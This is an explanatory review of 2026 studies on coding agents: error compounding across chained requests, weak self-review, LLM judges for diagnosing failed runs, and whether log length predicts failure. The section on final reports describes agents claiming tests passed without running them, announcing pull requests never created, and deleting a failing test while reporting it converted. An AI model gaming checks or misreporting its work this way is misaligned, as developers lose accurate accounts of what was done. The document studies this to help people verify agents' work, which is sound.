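*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measures what happens when an agent keeps building on work that it has wrongly treated as finished. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench (November 2026), has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Language models wrote each request from the tests that the developers had added at that point in the project's history. The agent completes one request, submits it, and receives the next in a fresh conversation, with the code it left behind as the starting point. Hidden tests check every submission, but the agent never receives the results.

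Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models in mini-swe-agent, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests. But the final code passed every hidden test in only 51% of chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%.

Much of the fall from 95% to 51% comes from compounding the chance of a mistake over 20 requests. An agent with an independent 95% chance of completing each request would complete 20 in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agents completed 39% of chains without a mistake, and reached 51% by repairing some mistakes before the end. The fall is therefore not evidence that agents get worse as they go.

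Cuadron and Gupta provide better evidence that mistakes spread. They measured how often an agent failed the next request after unknowingly submitting wrong work. For comparison, they gave the same model the same request, starting from the developers' correct code.

| Model | Failed the next request, on the developers' code | Failed the next request, after an undetected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 13.1% | 21.8% |
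| GPT-6 Astra | 13.5% | 28.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.6% | 25.0% |

The difference for Fable 5 could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Fable 5 and Kimi K3 also ran with different reasoning settings in the two conditions. When the earlier code was correct, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it. The average gap was one percentage point.

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, yet 59% of the wrong submissions followed a passing run. Submissions with a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a passing self-test was only weak evidence that the submitted work was right. FEATUREARC also found only a small difference between stages that ended on passing and failing self-tests. Testing may still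 have helped the agents, since they normally fix the bugs they find before submitting, and the comparison covers only the mistakes that remained.

Some of those mistakes were in features that the agent was not testing. In 38.5% of the chains that went wrong, the first failed submission passed all the tests for the new request and broke only earlier behaviour.

One example comes from cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. Request 8 was to add three decorators (labels placed above a function that change how Python treats it), each of which had to work alone. Request 9 was to make them work in combination. GPT-5.6 found the decorators in the latest commit and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It redesigned them, tested the combined form and submitted after all 41 application tests passed. The hidden test for request 9 passed, but two from request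 8 failed because two of the decorators no longer worked alone. Four of the other nine models broke the same two tests.

### How many failures were the benchmark's fault?

Some of the failures may be the benchmark's fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, labelled the 4,787 failed requests from each model's first attempt at the chains. It suspected the benchmark in 33% of them, usually because a hidden test seemed stricter than the written request. Claude Fable 5.1 then re-ran these cases and those without a label, 1,733 in total:

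| Verdict after re-running | Failed requests | Share of all 4,787 |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark was at fault | 795 | 17% |
| The agent was at fault | 743 | 16% |
| Undecided | 195 | 4% |

In an earlier sample, two model judges chose the same label only 55% of the time, so these shares are rough. For nearly all of the disputed requests, another model or another attempt had passed. This shows that the requests were solvable, but not that their wording was fair, because an agent can satisfy an unstated requirement by luck.

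If flaws in the benchmark caused about a sixth of the failures, the agents' true completion rate is higher than 51%. The finding about self-tests also becomes less certain, because an agent can't be expected to test for a requirement that nobody gave it.

### Can agents tell right code from wrong?

Cuadron and Gupta also asked the ten models to review finished code. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them correct, and could write and run its own tests. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

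As a reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of the wrong implementations and rejected 8% of the correct ones. GPT-6 Astra was stricter but no better, accepting 40% of the wrong implementations and rejecting 58% of the correct ones.

The task was harder than ordinary code review. Agents had already submitted every wrong implementation as finished, so the obvious mistakes were mostly gone. Unfair hidden tests also lower the score, since a reviewer who accepts code that meets the written request is counted as wrong if the code failed because of an unstated requirement.

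The three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37–52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct ones, so they favored their own code whether it was right or wrong. This is probably because a model tends to agree with its own reading of a request, even a mistaken one. If so, asking the same model to check the work in a second conversation is a poor substitute for an independent check.

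### What one "that's wrong" changes

In another experiment, after each failed request except the last, the agent was told that verification had failed, but not which test failed or why, and had one chance to repair the code. This raised average chain completion from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. In a related experiment, agents that had repaired a mistake failed the next request no more often than agents whose code had been correct all along.

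With the repairs, the share of chains in which the agent broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 points. Cuadron and Gupta attribute this rise to the repair starting in a fresh conversation, where the agent first has to rediscover how the code works.

GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their mistakes after the bare message and about 46% when the message named the failing tests. Repeating the bare message took roughly three rounds to reach the same rate. These messages came from the hidden tests, so they were always correct. A real user will sometimes reject correct work, but rejecting one correct submission in ten lowered completion by at most two points.

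### Defects that the request does not mention

BOBA-Bench mostly tests behaviour that the request specifies. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether agents avoid problems that nobody has mentioned. Its benchmark contains 212 pairs of pull requests (proposed code changes) from 35 projects in four languages. The first pull request in each pair introduced a defect, and the second repaired it a median of 88 days later. The agent receives only the task from the first pull request. The benchmark then runs the tests for both that task and the later repair.

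In one pair, a contributor changed how pytest recognises virtual environments (separate installations of Python packages). The new version looked for a standard marker file that environments made with the tool conda did not have, so pytest started collecting test files from installed packages. The change passed review, and users reported the problem 23 days later.

Across eleven models, agents completed the stated task in 60.7% of cases on average, but they completed it and avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 24.5% of cases. When agents received a description of the defect, average success rose to 91.2%.

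Each pair is in the benchmark because the original developers and reviewers missed the defect, so the human authors would score zero. The agents' low rates therefore don't show that they are worse than people at anticipating problems. And when an agent completes the first task and reports it as done, that report may be accurate.

The study and BOBA-Bench both found that agents can fix many mistakes they do not find on their own, and that reviewing the code helped little. In Patel and colleagues' experiments, popular code-review instructions did not raise the share of defects avoided. Prompts that told agents to look ahead raised that share, by 11 points for Claude Opus 5, but often lowered success on the stated task.

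A description of the defect led to success in 91.2% of cases, while most models in BOBA-Bench, which were told only "verification failed", left more than half of the mistakes in place. The two studies used different tasks, but much of this gap probably comes from the amount of information, since the BOBA-Bench models had to find the mistake themselves.

Gao's study also shows that a wrong fix can pass a test and an agent can then claim success. But in the `flush` case, the weak test came from the project's developers, so an agent that relied on it was not trusting its own work. Better self-tests would help with the mistakes in BOBA-Bench, but in Gao's case someone also has to check what the existing test measures.

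### What final reports leave out

A developer who delegates a task often reads only the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' work with coding agents. On average, the final message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. A model given only the final message could reconstruct about a fifth of the log, counted by type of action.

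A thin report can still be accurate. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, but a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Reports were almost equally thin whether or not the developer later had to change the agent's code (a difference of 1.6 percentage points). A short report is therefore no sign that the work went badly, though it gives the reader little to check.

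Some reports contained claims that the log did not support. One ended with "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched the test files for text and never run a test. In another, the agent announced a new pull request, but the log contained no command that created one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not estimate how common such claims are. They tried to check claims with a language model, but its verdicts agreed poorly with a human reader's (a kappa of 0.185) and were too favourable to the agents, so they drew no conclusions from them.

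They also found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to resemble the plan more than what it had done. The measure compares only the order of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Still, the finding is a reason to check that a planned test run took place.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the logs by hand and found that 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of cases, where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% of the claims overstated success.

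In one of these cases, an agent said it had fixed an error about missing database tables, but it had not confirmed that the fix worked. The code it had added to create the tables discarded every database command because each began with a comment, so the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

Serious cases are much rarer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to search about 8,600 sessions for overselling, meaning false, misleading or overconfident statements about the work. The sessions came from SWE-chat and from Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study in August 2026. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had significant consequences. Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own.

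Both studies used SWE-chat, so the gap between 37% and 1.8% comes largely from their different thresholds for what to count. Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim, including small ones that a developer might never notice.

In Zhang's example, an agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that parts of a program work together. When one test kept failing, the agent deleted it. The agent mentioned the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it told the user "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick beside it. A reader of the log could find the deletion in both the reasoning and the edits. Agents also fabricate outright, mostly after lock-in, according to *Failure as a Process*.

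### Checks before accepting "done"

The following checks address these problems, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Find the command behind each claimed result. If the report says that the tests pass, the log should contain a test run after the last relevant edit, with output that shows which tests ran.
2. Look through the edits for deleted, skipped or weakened tests. If an expected value has changed, the task should give a reason for the new value.
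3. Compare the expected values in the agent's own tests with the task description, not with the code. For `"1.5h"`, the reader should work out 5400 before looking at what the function returns.
4. Undo the fix, or replace the new function with a stub, and run the tests again. At least one should fail. If they all still pass, they are not testing the change.
5. Run the older tests and try features from earlier requests. After a change to how `parse_duration` handles hours, `"90m"` should still return 5400.
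6. Use the new feature with an input that the agent did not try, before asking for more work that depends on it. If something is wrong, tell the agent the input, the result and the expected result, because a bare "that's wrong" leaves it to guess.

The amount of checking should depend on how the code will be used. A throwaway script may need only the first check, while code that other work will build on justifies all six. None of them will reliably find a defect like the one in pytest, which appeared only in environments that the contributor and the reviewers had not considered.

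## Can a language model read the logs reliably?

Researchers can check one log by hand, but they often need labels for thousands. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three annotators spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run, although most of the logs had ten steps or fewer. At that rate, labelling the 143,209 runs that Badertdinov and Golubev analysed would take more than 65,000 hours. Researchers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or explains another model's log. Many figures in the earlier sections depend on such judges.

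### How a judge works

The procedure usually starts with a rubric, which defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) wrote one for RootSE, their benchmark of 102 failed coding runs. Under this rubric, a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, not while it is still considering several explanations.

The researchers then decide what the judge receives besides the log. In RootSE, it receives the task description, the failing hidden test and its error message, and, in one of two settings, the reference patch. The judge returns a label, ideally with the steps or quotations that support it. People label a sample independently, and the researchers compare those labels with the judge's and settle the disagreements.

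Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) added several safeguards in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*. In their experiment, SWE-Touch, a simulated user edited the code during the run in a way that conflicted with the task. The researchers wanted to know why 526 runs had failed on tasks that the same models could solve without interference. Two separate calls to GPT-5.5 assigned each run one of seven failure types, without access to the agent's model name or the reference patch. The instructions were to cite numbered events from the log, give more weight to code and test output than to the agent's stated intentions, and answer "insufficient evidence" if the evidence did not support any cause. A third call decided the 32 runs on which the first two disagreed.

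The two judges agreed on 93.9% of the runs, which shows that the labels are repeatable. But the judges were the same model with the same instructions, so they probably shared many mistakes, and their agreement does not show that the labels are correct.

### Detecting a behaviour

A judge could be asked three questions about the `parse_duration` run in which the agent changed the test: whether the agent changed an expected value, at which step the run went wrong, and why. It can answer the first from the edits alone. To pick step 6, it has to compare each step with the agent's task, and to name the cause, it has to explain why the agent distrusted the test.

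Language models can detect a behaviour fairly well when the evidence is in one place. Human reviewers checked a sample of the breakdowns that GPT-5.4 found in developers' sessions and confirmed 93% of them, although that figure doesn't measure how many it missed. Models did much worse at checking the claims in a final report against a whole log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured agreement with a human reader on that task and found a kappa of only 0.185.

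Two projects from 2025 list behaviours to look for. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes MAST, which lists 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. TRAIL has 20 error types and 148 annotated logs, but according to Wang and colleagues only 30 of those logs involve software engineering. TRAIL's annotators also marked every plausible error, so a judge can match their labels without identifying which error made the run fail.

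### Finding the step

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for finding that error, from failed web-research tasks. Its annotators read the logs to find the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed. They did not rerun any tasks to check their judgments.

The best method had GPT-4o read one step at a time and stop at the first apparent mistake. It found the right step in 14.2% of runs. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it was right in about 13% of the short logs, below the 19% expected from random guessing.

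Results improved in 2026, mainly because researchers stopped giving the judge the whole log at once. TrajAudit hides tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error". It drafts a diagnosis from the failing test, then lets the judge reopen hidden output. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested RCTA on longer logs, which averaged 156 steps. RCTA summarises sections of the log, selects suspicious steps, rereads their original text and checks whether the error came from an earlier instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which a judge found the exact step.

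| Benchmark | Failed runs | Whole log in one prompt | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RootSE | 102 | 24.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 55.9% (TrajAudit with Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LongRCA Bench, all tasks | 1,140 | 7.6% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 24.1% (RCTA with DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| LongRCA Bench, SWE-bench Pro tasks | 128 | 1.6% (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 38.3% (RCTA with DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| LongRCA-Mini, a fixed subset | 200 | 17.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 31.5% (RCTA with Kimi K3) |

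RootSE is probably easier than everyday diagnosis, because Wang and colleagues kept only runs that failed exactly one hidden test. TrajAudit with Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three steps of the label in 70.6% of runs, which may be close enough for a person who then reads that part of the log.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports accuracies of only 12.8% to 23.3% on SWE-bench Pro for four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, but a better model may not help much by itself. On LongRCA-Mini, RCTA scored between 27.0% and 31.5% with four of the five models tested, and 13.5% with the smallest.

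*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure, from a simple classifier rather than a language model. The classifier was trained on the words and character sequences in labelled logs. In November 2026 it found the exact step of the error in 90.9% of runs on Who&When Pro, where researchers had planted the errors and the logs averaged about six steps. On natural failures from another benchmark, TraceElephant, it found the exact step in 27.1% of runs.

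The classifier may have partly learned what planted errors look like in familiar logs. On Who&When Pro, its accuracy fell to 49.0% on agent frameworks that weren't in its training data, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step. A high score on planted errors is therefore weak evidence that a tool can diagnose real ones.

### Naming the cause

A judge names the cause correctly if its explanation matches the annotators' in meaning. TrajAudit with Claude Sonnet 4.5 named the right cause in 52.9% of RootSE runs and found the exact step in 52.0%. With the whole log in one prompt, the same model named the right cause more often than the right step (42.4% against 24.5%). Naming the cause can therefore be easier than finding the step, at least as RootSE scores it, because the step number has to match exactly.

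Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded these explanations, including its own. Its grades matched human readers' grades in 93.3% of a sample of 180. But comparing two short explanations is much easier than finding the cause of a failure in a log.

### How reliable are the human labels?

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be due to problems with the labels. On LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons and were more than 20 steps apart in 38.1%. Experts reviewed the disagreements before settling on the final labels.

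In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 Who&When runs and considered the label doubtful in 14 of them. In nine of these, the agent had tried several separate plans, each with its own possible error. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that exact-step accuracy depends partly on whether a run has a single decisive step.

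### Typical mistakes

A judge that is told a run failed may mistake an ordinary step for the cause, because most successful runs also contain errors that the agent recovers from. The benchmarks above contain only failed runs, so they don't measure how often a judge would find a "decisive error" in a successful one.

Giving the judge the reference patch is a related risk. On RootSE, the patch helped the methods that only read the log, but TrajAudit's accuracy was 49.0% with the patch and 52.0% without. Wang and colleagues suggest that the patch draws attention to code edits and away from earlier planning mistakes. The difference is only three runs, so this explanation needs more evidence.

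Judges can also blame a later symptom instead of the original error. In a travel-planning run from LongRCA Bench, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected an unrelated mistake in the food budget but left the hotel total wrong. A judge that focused on the correction would miss the earlier error that made the plan fail. People also blame later symptoms, as the engineer in Shen and colleagues' study usually did.

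Another mistake is to accept the agent's account of its own work. In the `parse_duration` run, a judge that accepted the agent's claim that "the expected value in the test is wrong" would record a sensible test update instead of a hidden bug. SWE-Touch's judges therefore had to give code and test output more weight than stated intentions. Judges can also misread the agent's actions. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the judge concluded that an agent could not find a data file, although the agent had already opened it.

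Long logs make relevant details easy to miss. Tool output makes up about three quarters of the text in RootSE. TrajAudit's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 38.2% without the step that hides irrelevant output. In the original Who&When experiments, accuracy was close to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. But length is not the only difficulty, since TrajAudit did better on RootSE's longest logs, with at least 71 steps, than on those with 53 to 70 (55.0% against 46.7%).

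Small changes to the prompt can alter the labels considerably. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a short reminder of the annotators' rules, GPT-4o's accuracy on one part of Who&When rose from 6% to 24%. So if two studies use different prompts, they may report different rates of the same failure because of the judges rather than the agents.

### Changing a step and running again

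Correcting the suspected step and rerunning the agent from there is a stronger test of a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues did this for 30 RootSE runs. Their annotators corrected each labelled step without consulting the reference patch, and all 30 runs then succeeded. This is good evidence that the labelled steps mattered, but a correction at some other step might have worked too.

DoVer, published in December 2025, automates the test for systems in which one agent directs others. It divides a failed run into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agent makes a new plan. For each attempt, a language model identifies a suspected error and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that point. The system then runs three times from that point. Restarting partway through a run requires saved states, which ordinary logs lack, so Ma and colleagues had to run the Who&When tasks again.

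A diagnosis counts as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents usually follow the new instruction but neither succeed nor make clear progress.

| Tasks | Interventions | Successful reruns | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general questions), mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
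| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (maths) | 198 | 49.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

(The remaining diagnoses were partly confirmed, because the reruns made progress without succeeding.)

Many tests were inconclusive because the agents did not carry out the new instruction. In one case, a browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down only one screen. Its failure on the rerun was therefore not evidence for or against the diagnosis.

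*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) tests individual steps instead of starting from one suspected step. For each step, a language model writes three replacements, and CausalFlow marks the step as causal if at least one of them turns the failed run into a success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) on four benchmarks.

That number needs several qualifications:

- CausalFlow ran real tests only for MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, where it repaired 201 of 488 failures. For the other three benchmarks, a language model mostly predicted whether the changed run would succeed.
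- The MBPP counts are inconsistent. The 523 successes and 488 failures add up to 1,011 runs, but the benchmark has 974 problems.
- The prompt for writing replacements includes the correct answer, with an instruction not to use it directly. Removing the answer slightly improved the results on MBPP, but on one web-search benchmark it cut the success rate of replacements from 62.6% to 41.4%.

Repairing a solution by changing one step also does not prove that the step caused the failure. On MBPP, a method that criticises and rewrites the whole solution repaired 80.3% of its failures without identifying any step. Many of these problems were evidently easy to solve on another attempt.

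### Why one successful rerun is not enough

An agent can fail a task once and solve it the next time without any correction. If the suspected step was harmless and each rerun from that point succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in three reruns is 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and the chance of at least two is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

| Chance of success per rerun | At least 1 of 3 succeeds (CausalFlow's rule) | At least 2 of 3 succeed (DoVer's rule) |
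|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% |

With three independent reruns per step, each with a 20% chance of success, CausalFlow's rule would mark a harmless step as a cause of the failure almost half the time. Across ten harmless steps, the chance of marking at least one is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. DoVer's rule is stricter, but it also gives many false confirmations on tasks that the agent often solves anyway.

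A sound test therefore needs reruns with the original step as well as with the changed one:

effect of the change = *P*(success with the changed step) − *P*(success with the original step)

If 21 of 30 reruns succeed with the change and 6 of 30 without it, the change clearly helped. If the counts are 21 and 19, the agent was probably unlucky the first time. Canale and Soulis tested their supervisors this way.

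Even a large effect can be misleading if the replacement contains new information. In the `parse_duration` run, suppose a researcher changes step 3, a harmless compile step, by adding the thought "The task requires 5400, so the test is right." The agent might then correct the function at step 6, although step 3 had nothing to do with the original mistake. The researcher can check for this by inserting the same sentence at several other steps. If it works equally well there, the run succeeded because of the information, and the experiment is not evidence that step 3 caused the failure.

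## Does a long or repetitive log mean a weak agent?

Counting steps takes far less work than testing one step with dozens of reruns, so researchers and tool builders often treat a long or repetitive log as a warning sign. There is good evidence that failed runs are longer on average. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) found this for three agents on both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, with gaps between 12.6% and 82.5%. They counted each thought, action and result as a separate step. The table gives their figures for Verified.

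| Agent | Mean steps, successful runs | Mean steps, failed runs | Standard deviation, successful / failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 | 99 | 40 / 81 |
| SWE-agent | 152 | 180 | 56 / 59 |
| Prometheus | 147 | 221 | 74 / 134 |

The lengths of failed runs also varied more, although the difference was small for SWE-agent.

Most failing agents found the right files. On SWE-bench Lite, 72–81% of failed patches changed every file in the reference patch. On SWE-bench Verified, the range was 59–67%, which the paper's abstract doesn't mention. Successful patches changed every reference file in 92–97% of cases.

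The table already contains a reason not to judge agents by length. SWE-agent's successful runs were longer than OpenHands' failed ones, yet SWE-agent resolved 333 of the Verified tasks and OpenHands 265. (SWE-agent was also using a newer model.)

### How hard tasks produce the pattern

Suppose an agent makes ten runs on each of two invented tasks. On the easy task, every run takes 20 steps and nine succeed. On the hard task, every run takes 60 steps and one succeeds. The averages are:

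- successful runs: (9 × 20 + 1 × 60) / 10 = 24 steps
- failed runs: (1 × 20 + 9 × 60) / 10 = 56 steps

Failed runs are more than twice as long overall, although length is unrelated to success within each task. Difficulty is a confounder, meaning that it affects both run length and success.

The same problem affects programs that predict from a log whether a run will fail. Their usual score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success is rated more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A pooled AUC compares runs across all tasks, and a within-task AUC compares only runs on the same task.

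Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two Django tasks. An agent solves django-10914 in nine of ten runs and django-10973 in one of ten. A predictor that never reads the logs gives every run on the first task a 90% chance of success and every run on the second a 10% chance. Ten successes and ten failures make 100 pairs:

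| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Prediction | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Right | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The pooled AUC is 90/100 = 0.90. The within-task AUC uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, all of them ties, so it is 0.50. In general, if *w* is the share of pairs that come from the same task:

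AUC(pooled) = *w* × AUC(within) + (1 − *w*) × AUC(between tasks)

In the example, *w* is 18%, but it is very small in a benchmark with hundreds or thousands of tasks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found values below 0.07% in their data when counting pairs that share both the task and the model, so the pooled score depends almost entirely on comparisons between different tasks or models.

This makes high published scores hard to interpret. Recent failure predictors report pooled AUCs of 0.85 to 0.94. On 80,036 SWE-agent runs by three Llama 3 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached 0.945 using only the same model's failure rate on the same task in its other runs. They also rebuilt one published predictor, Automata, and matched its pooled score on complete logs. After one turn, the rebuilt predictor's within-task AUC was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance.

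### Can the start of a log reveal that a run will fail?

Srinivasan and colleagues studied this question in *Continue or Restart?* (October 2026), using 147,002 runs from four combinations of open-weight model and scaffold. Outcomes clustered strongly by task. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all runs on each task ended the same way, was between 0.71 and 0.82.

They stopped reading each log at fixed points and tried to predict the outcome from counts of files read, repeated commands, errors, edits and test runs. After 20,000 tokens, the within-task AUC was 0.49–0.50 in all four settings. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which read recent parts of the log itself, also scored 0.50 on the main set of runs (OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-480B). On that set, the count-based predictor improved only slowly as the runs continued:

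| Tokens read | Runs still active | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93% | 0.52 |
| 40,000 | 69% | 0.54 |
| 60,000 | 23% | 0.56 |

By 20,000 tokens, the agent had run tests in 87.5% of these runs, so Srinivasan and colleagues argue that a lack of testing cannot explain the result. But it had edited code in only 32.8% of the runs by then. In at least 54.7%, therefore, it had tested only the original code, which may help locate the bug but cannot show whether a fix works.

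Whether a run succeeds may also be largely settled before a predictor can detect it, since the largest drop in Shen and colleagues' reruns often came at an ordinary early read or search. Counting searches does not distinguish a search that leads to the right class from one that leads to the wrong one. The small language model had a better chance of detecting the difference, but it could read at most 4,096 tokens at a time. A stronger model that read the whole log might do better.

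Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues obtained similar results with other methods. On runs by the model Laguna-XS.2, the length of the log so far had a within-task AUC of 0.502–0.503 during the first ten turns. Predictors using the model's internal activations averaged 0.513. A predictor given complete logs reached 0.656, so successful and failed runs eventually look different.

Failures by weaker models were easier to recognise. For the Llama 3 models, the within-task AUC rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after 20. In a separate comparison of 17 models, the AUC was 0.832 for the weakest and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The individual scores are rough because that data set has only 1,000 within-task pairs across all 17 models, but the overall trend was statistically significant. Warning signs found in older models' logs may therefore work less well on current models.

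The pattern is similar in general tool-use tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. Successful runs stayed closer to the set of tools that most successful runs shared, but their difference from failed runs became significant only three quarters of the way through. Lee concludes that runs fail through gradual drift rather than a single early mistake. But the measure records only which tools an agent used, so it would miss an early mistake made with the right tool, such as a search for the wrong name.

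A live monitor also can't use checkpoints like "three quarters of the way through", because nobody knows how long a run will be until it ends. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested Automata a quarter of the way through each run, its AUC was 0.630. At a fixed turn with a similar amount of log to read, it was 0.566. Much of the difference came from information about the run's final length.

### Is it worth stopping a run and starting again?

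If a monitor cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones, restarting mostly wastes the work already done. Srinivasan and colleagues measured this by replaying recorded runs. After 20,000 tokens, they stopped some runs, chosen either by predicted success or at random, and replaced each with another recorded run on the same task. The two attempts shared one token budget. Varying the budget and the share of runs stopped gave 224 configurations.

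Letting the original run continue was better in 216 of them. It solved at least as many tasks with no more tokens, and either solved more tasks or used fewer tokens. Seven were exact ties. In the last, restarting raised the solve rate by 0.003 percentage points but used 376 more tokens per attempt.

The count of 216 overstates the evidence somewhat. Half of the configurations had budgets of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which left only 10,000 or 30,000 for the second attempt. Between 91% and 100% of runs needed more than that, so restarting had almost no chance of succeeding. The larger budgets are a fairer test, and continuing still did better in 111 of 112 configurations. For SWE-agent with Qwen3.5 and a budget of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved the task in 28.7% of attempts, while restarting the half with the worst predicted outcomes solved it in 20.7% and used slightly more tokens.

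Using predicted success to choose which runs to stop and restart beat choosing them at random in two settings, by up to 1.98 percentage points. About 1.75 points of that gain came from stopping more runs on tasks where stopping a run risked little, and only 0.24 came from picking out the worse attempts within a task. Comparing the predictor only with random restarts would have made it look useful.

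All these restarts were cold, meaning the new run received nothing from the old one. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that keeps the interrupted run's edits. A small monitor reads the task and the last eight steps, and can raise an alarm only after the first 20 steps. After an alarm, the agent starts a new conversation with a tool to inspect, apply or remove the old edits. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified tasks, with the monitor set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded.

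| Method | Resolve rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts | 66.6% | none |
| Cold restart | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| Restart with saved edits | 71.8% | 43.8% |

Saved edits helped partly by limiting the damage from false alarms. Of the runs that the monitor stopped by mistake, 27.5% failed after a cold restart, compared with 8.8% when the agent could reuse its edits.

This result is compatible with *Continue or Restart?*, because each new run received a fresh budget and the system used 43.8% more tokens overall. Wang and colleagues did not test whether new runs with saved edits would beat uninterrupted runs at the same token use. The system also let the interrupted agent finish its current round of edits, so the retry benefited from some extra work.

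The experiment also directly tested length as a warning sign. For the same model, a second rule stopped runs based only on step count, again set to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. It caught 50.9% of failing runs, compared with 68.3% for the monitor. Of the runs it stopped, 48% would have succeeded, so a long log alone is a poor reason to end a run.

### What changes when the task stays the same

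In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) compared 9,374 runs by 19 agents, each of which attempted nearly all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks once. The relationship between run length and failure depended on what they held fixed. The last row of the table adds a result for Laguna-XS.2 that covers only the beginning of each run.

| Held fixed | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Task | Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14% to 112% |
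| Task | Agent | Successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 tasks (63%) |
| Agent and task | Repeated attempts | Length during the first ten turns did not predict the outcome |

The middle row covers the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. Successful runs on these tasks averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs averaged 39.6. The successful runs come disproportionately from stronger agents, which may write longer logs for other reasons, such as testing more, so the difference doesn't show that taking more steps helps. With only one run per agent and task, Mehtiyev and Assunção could not compare successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task.

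They then looked for behaviours that went with success across the 19 agents:

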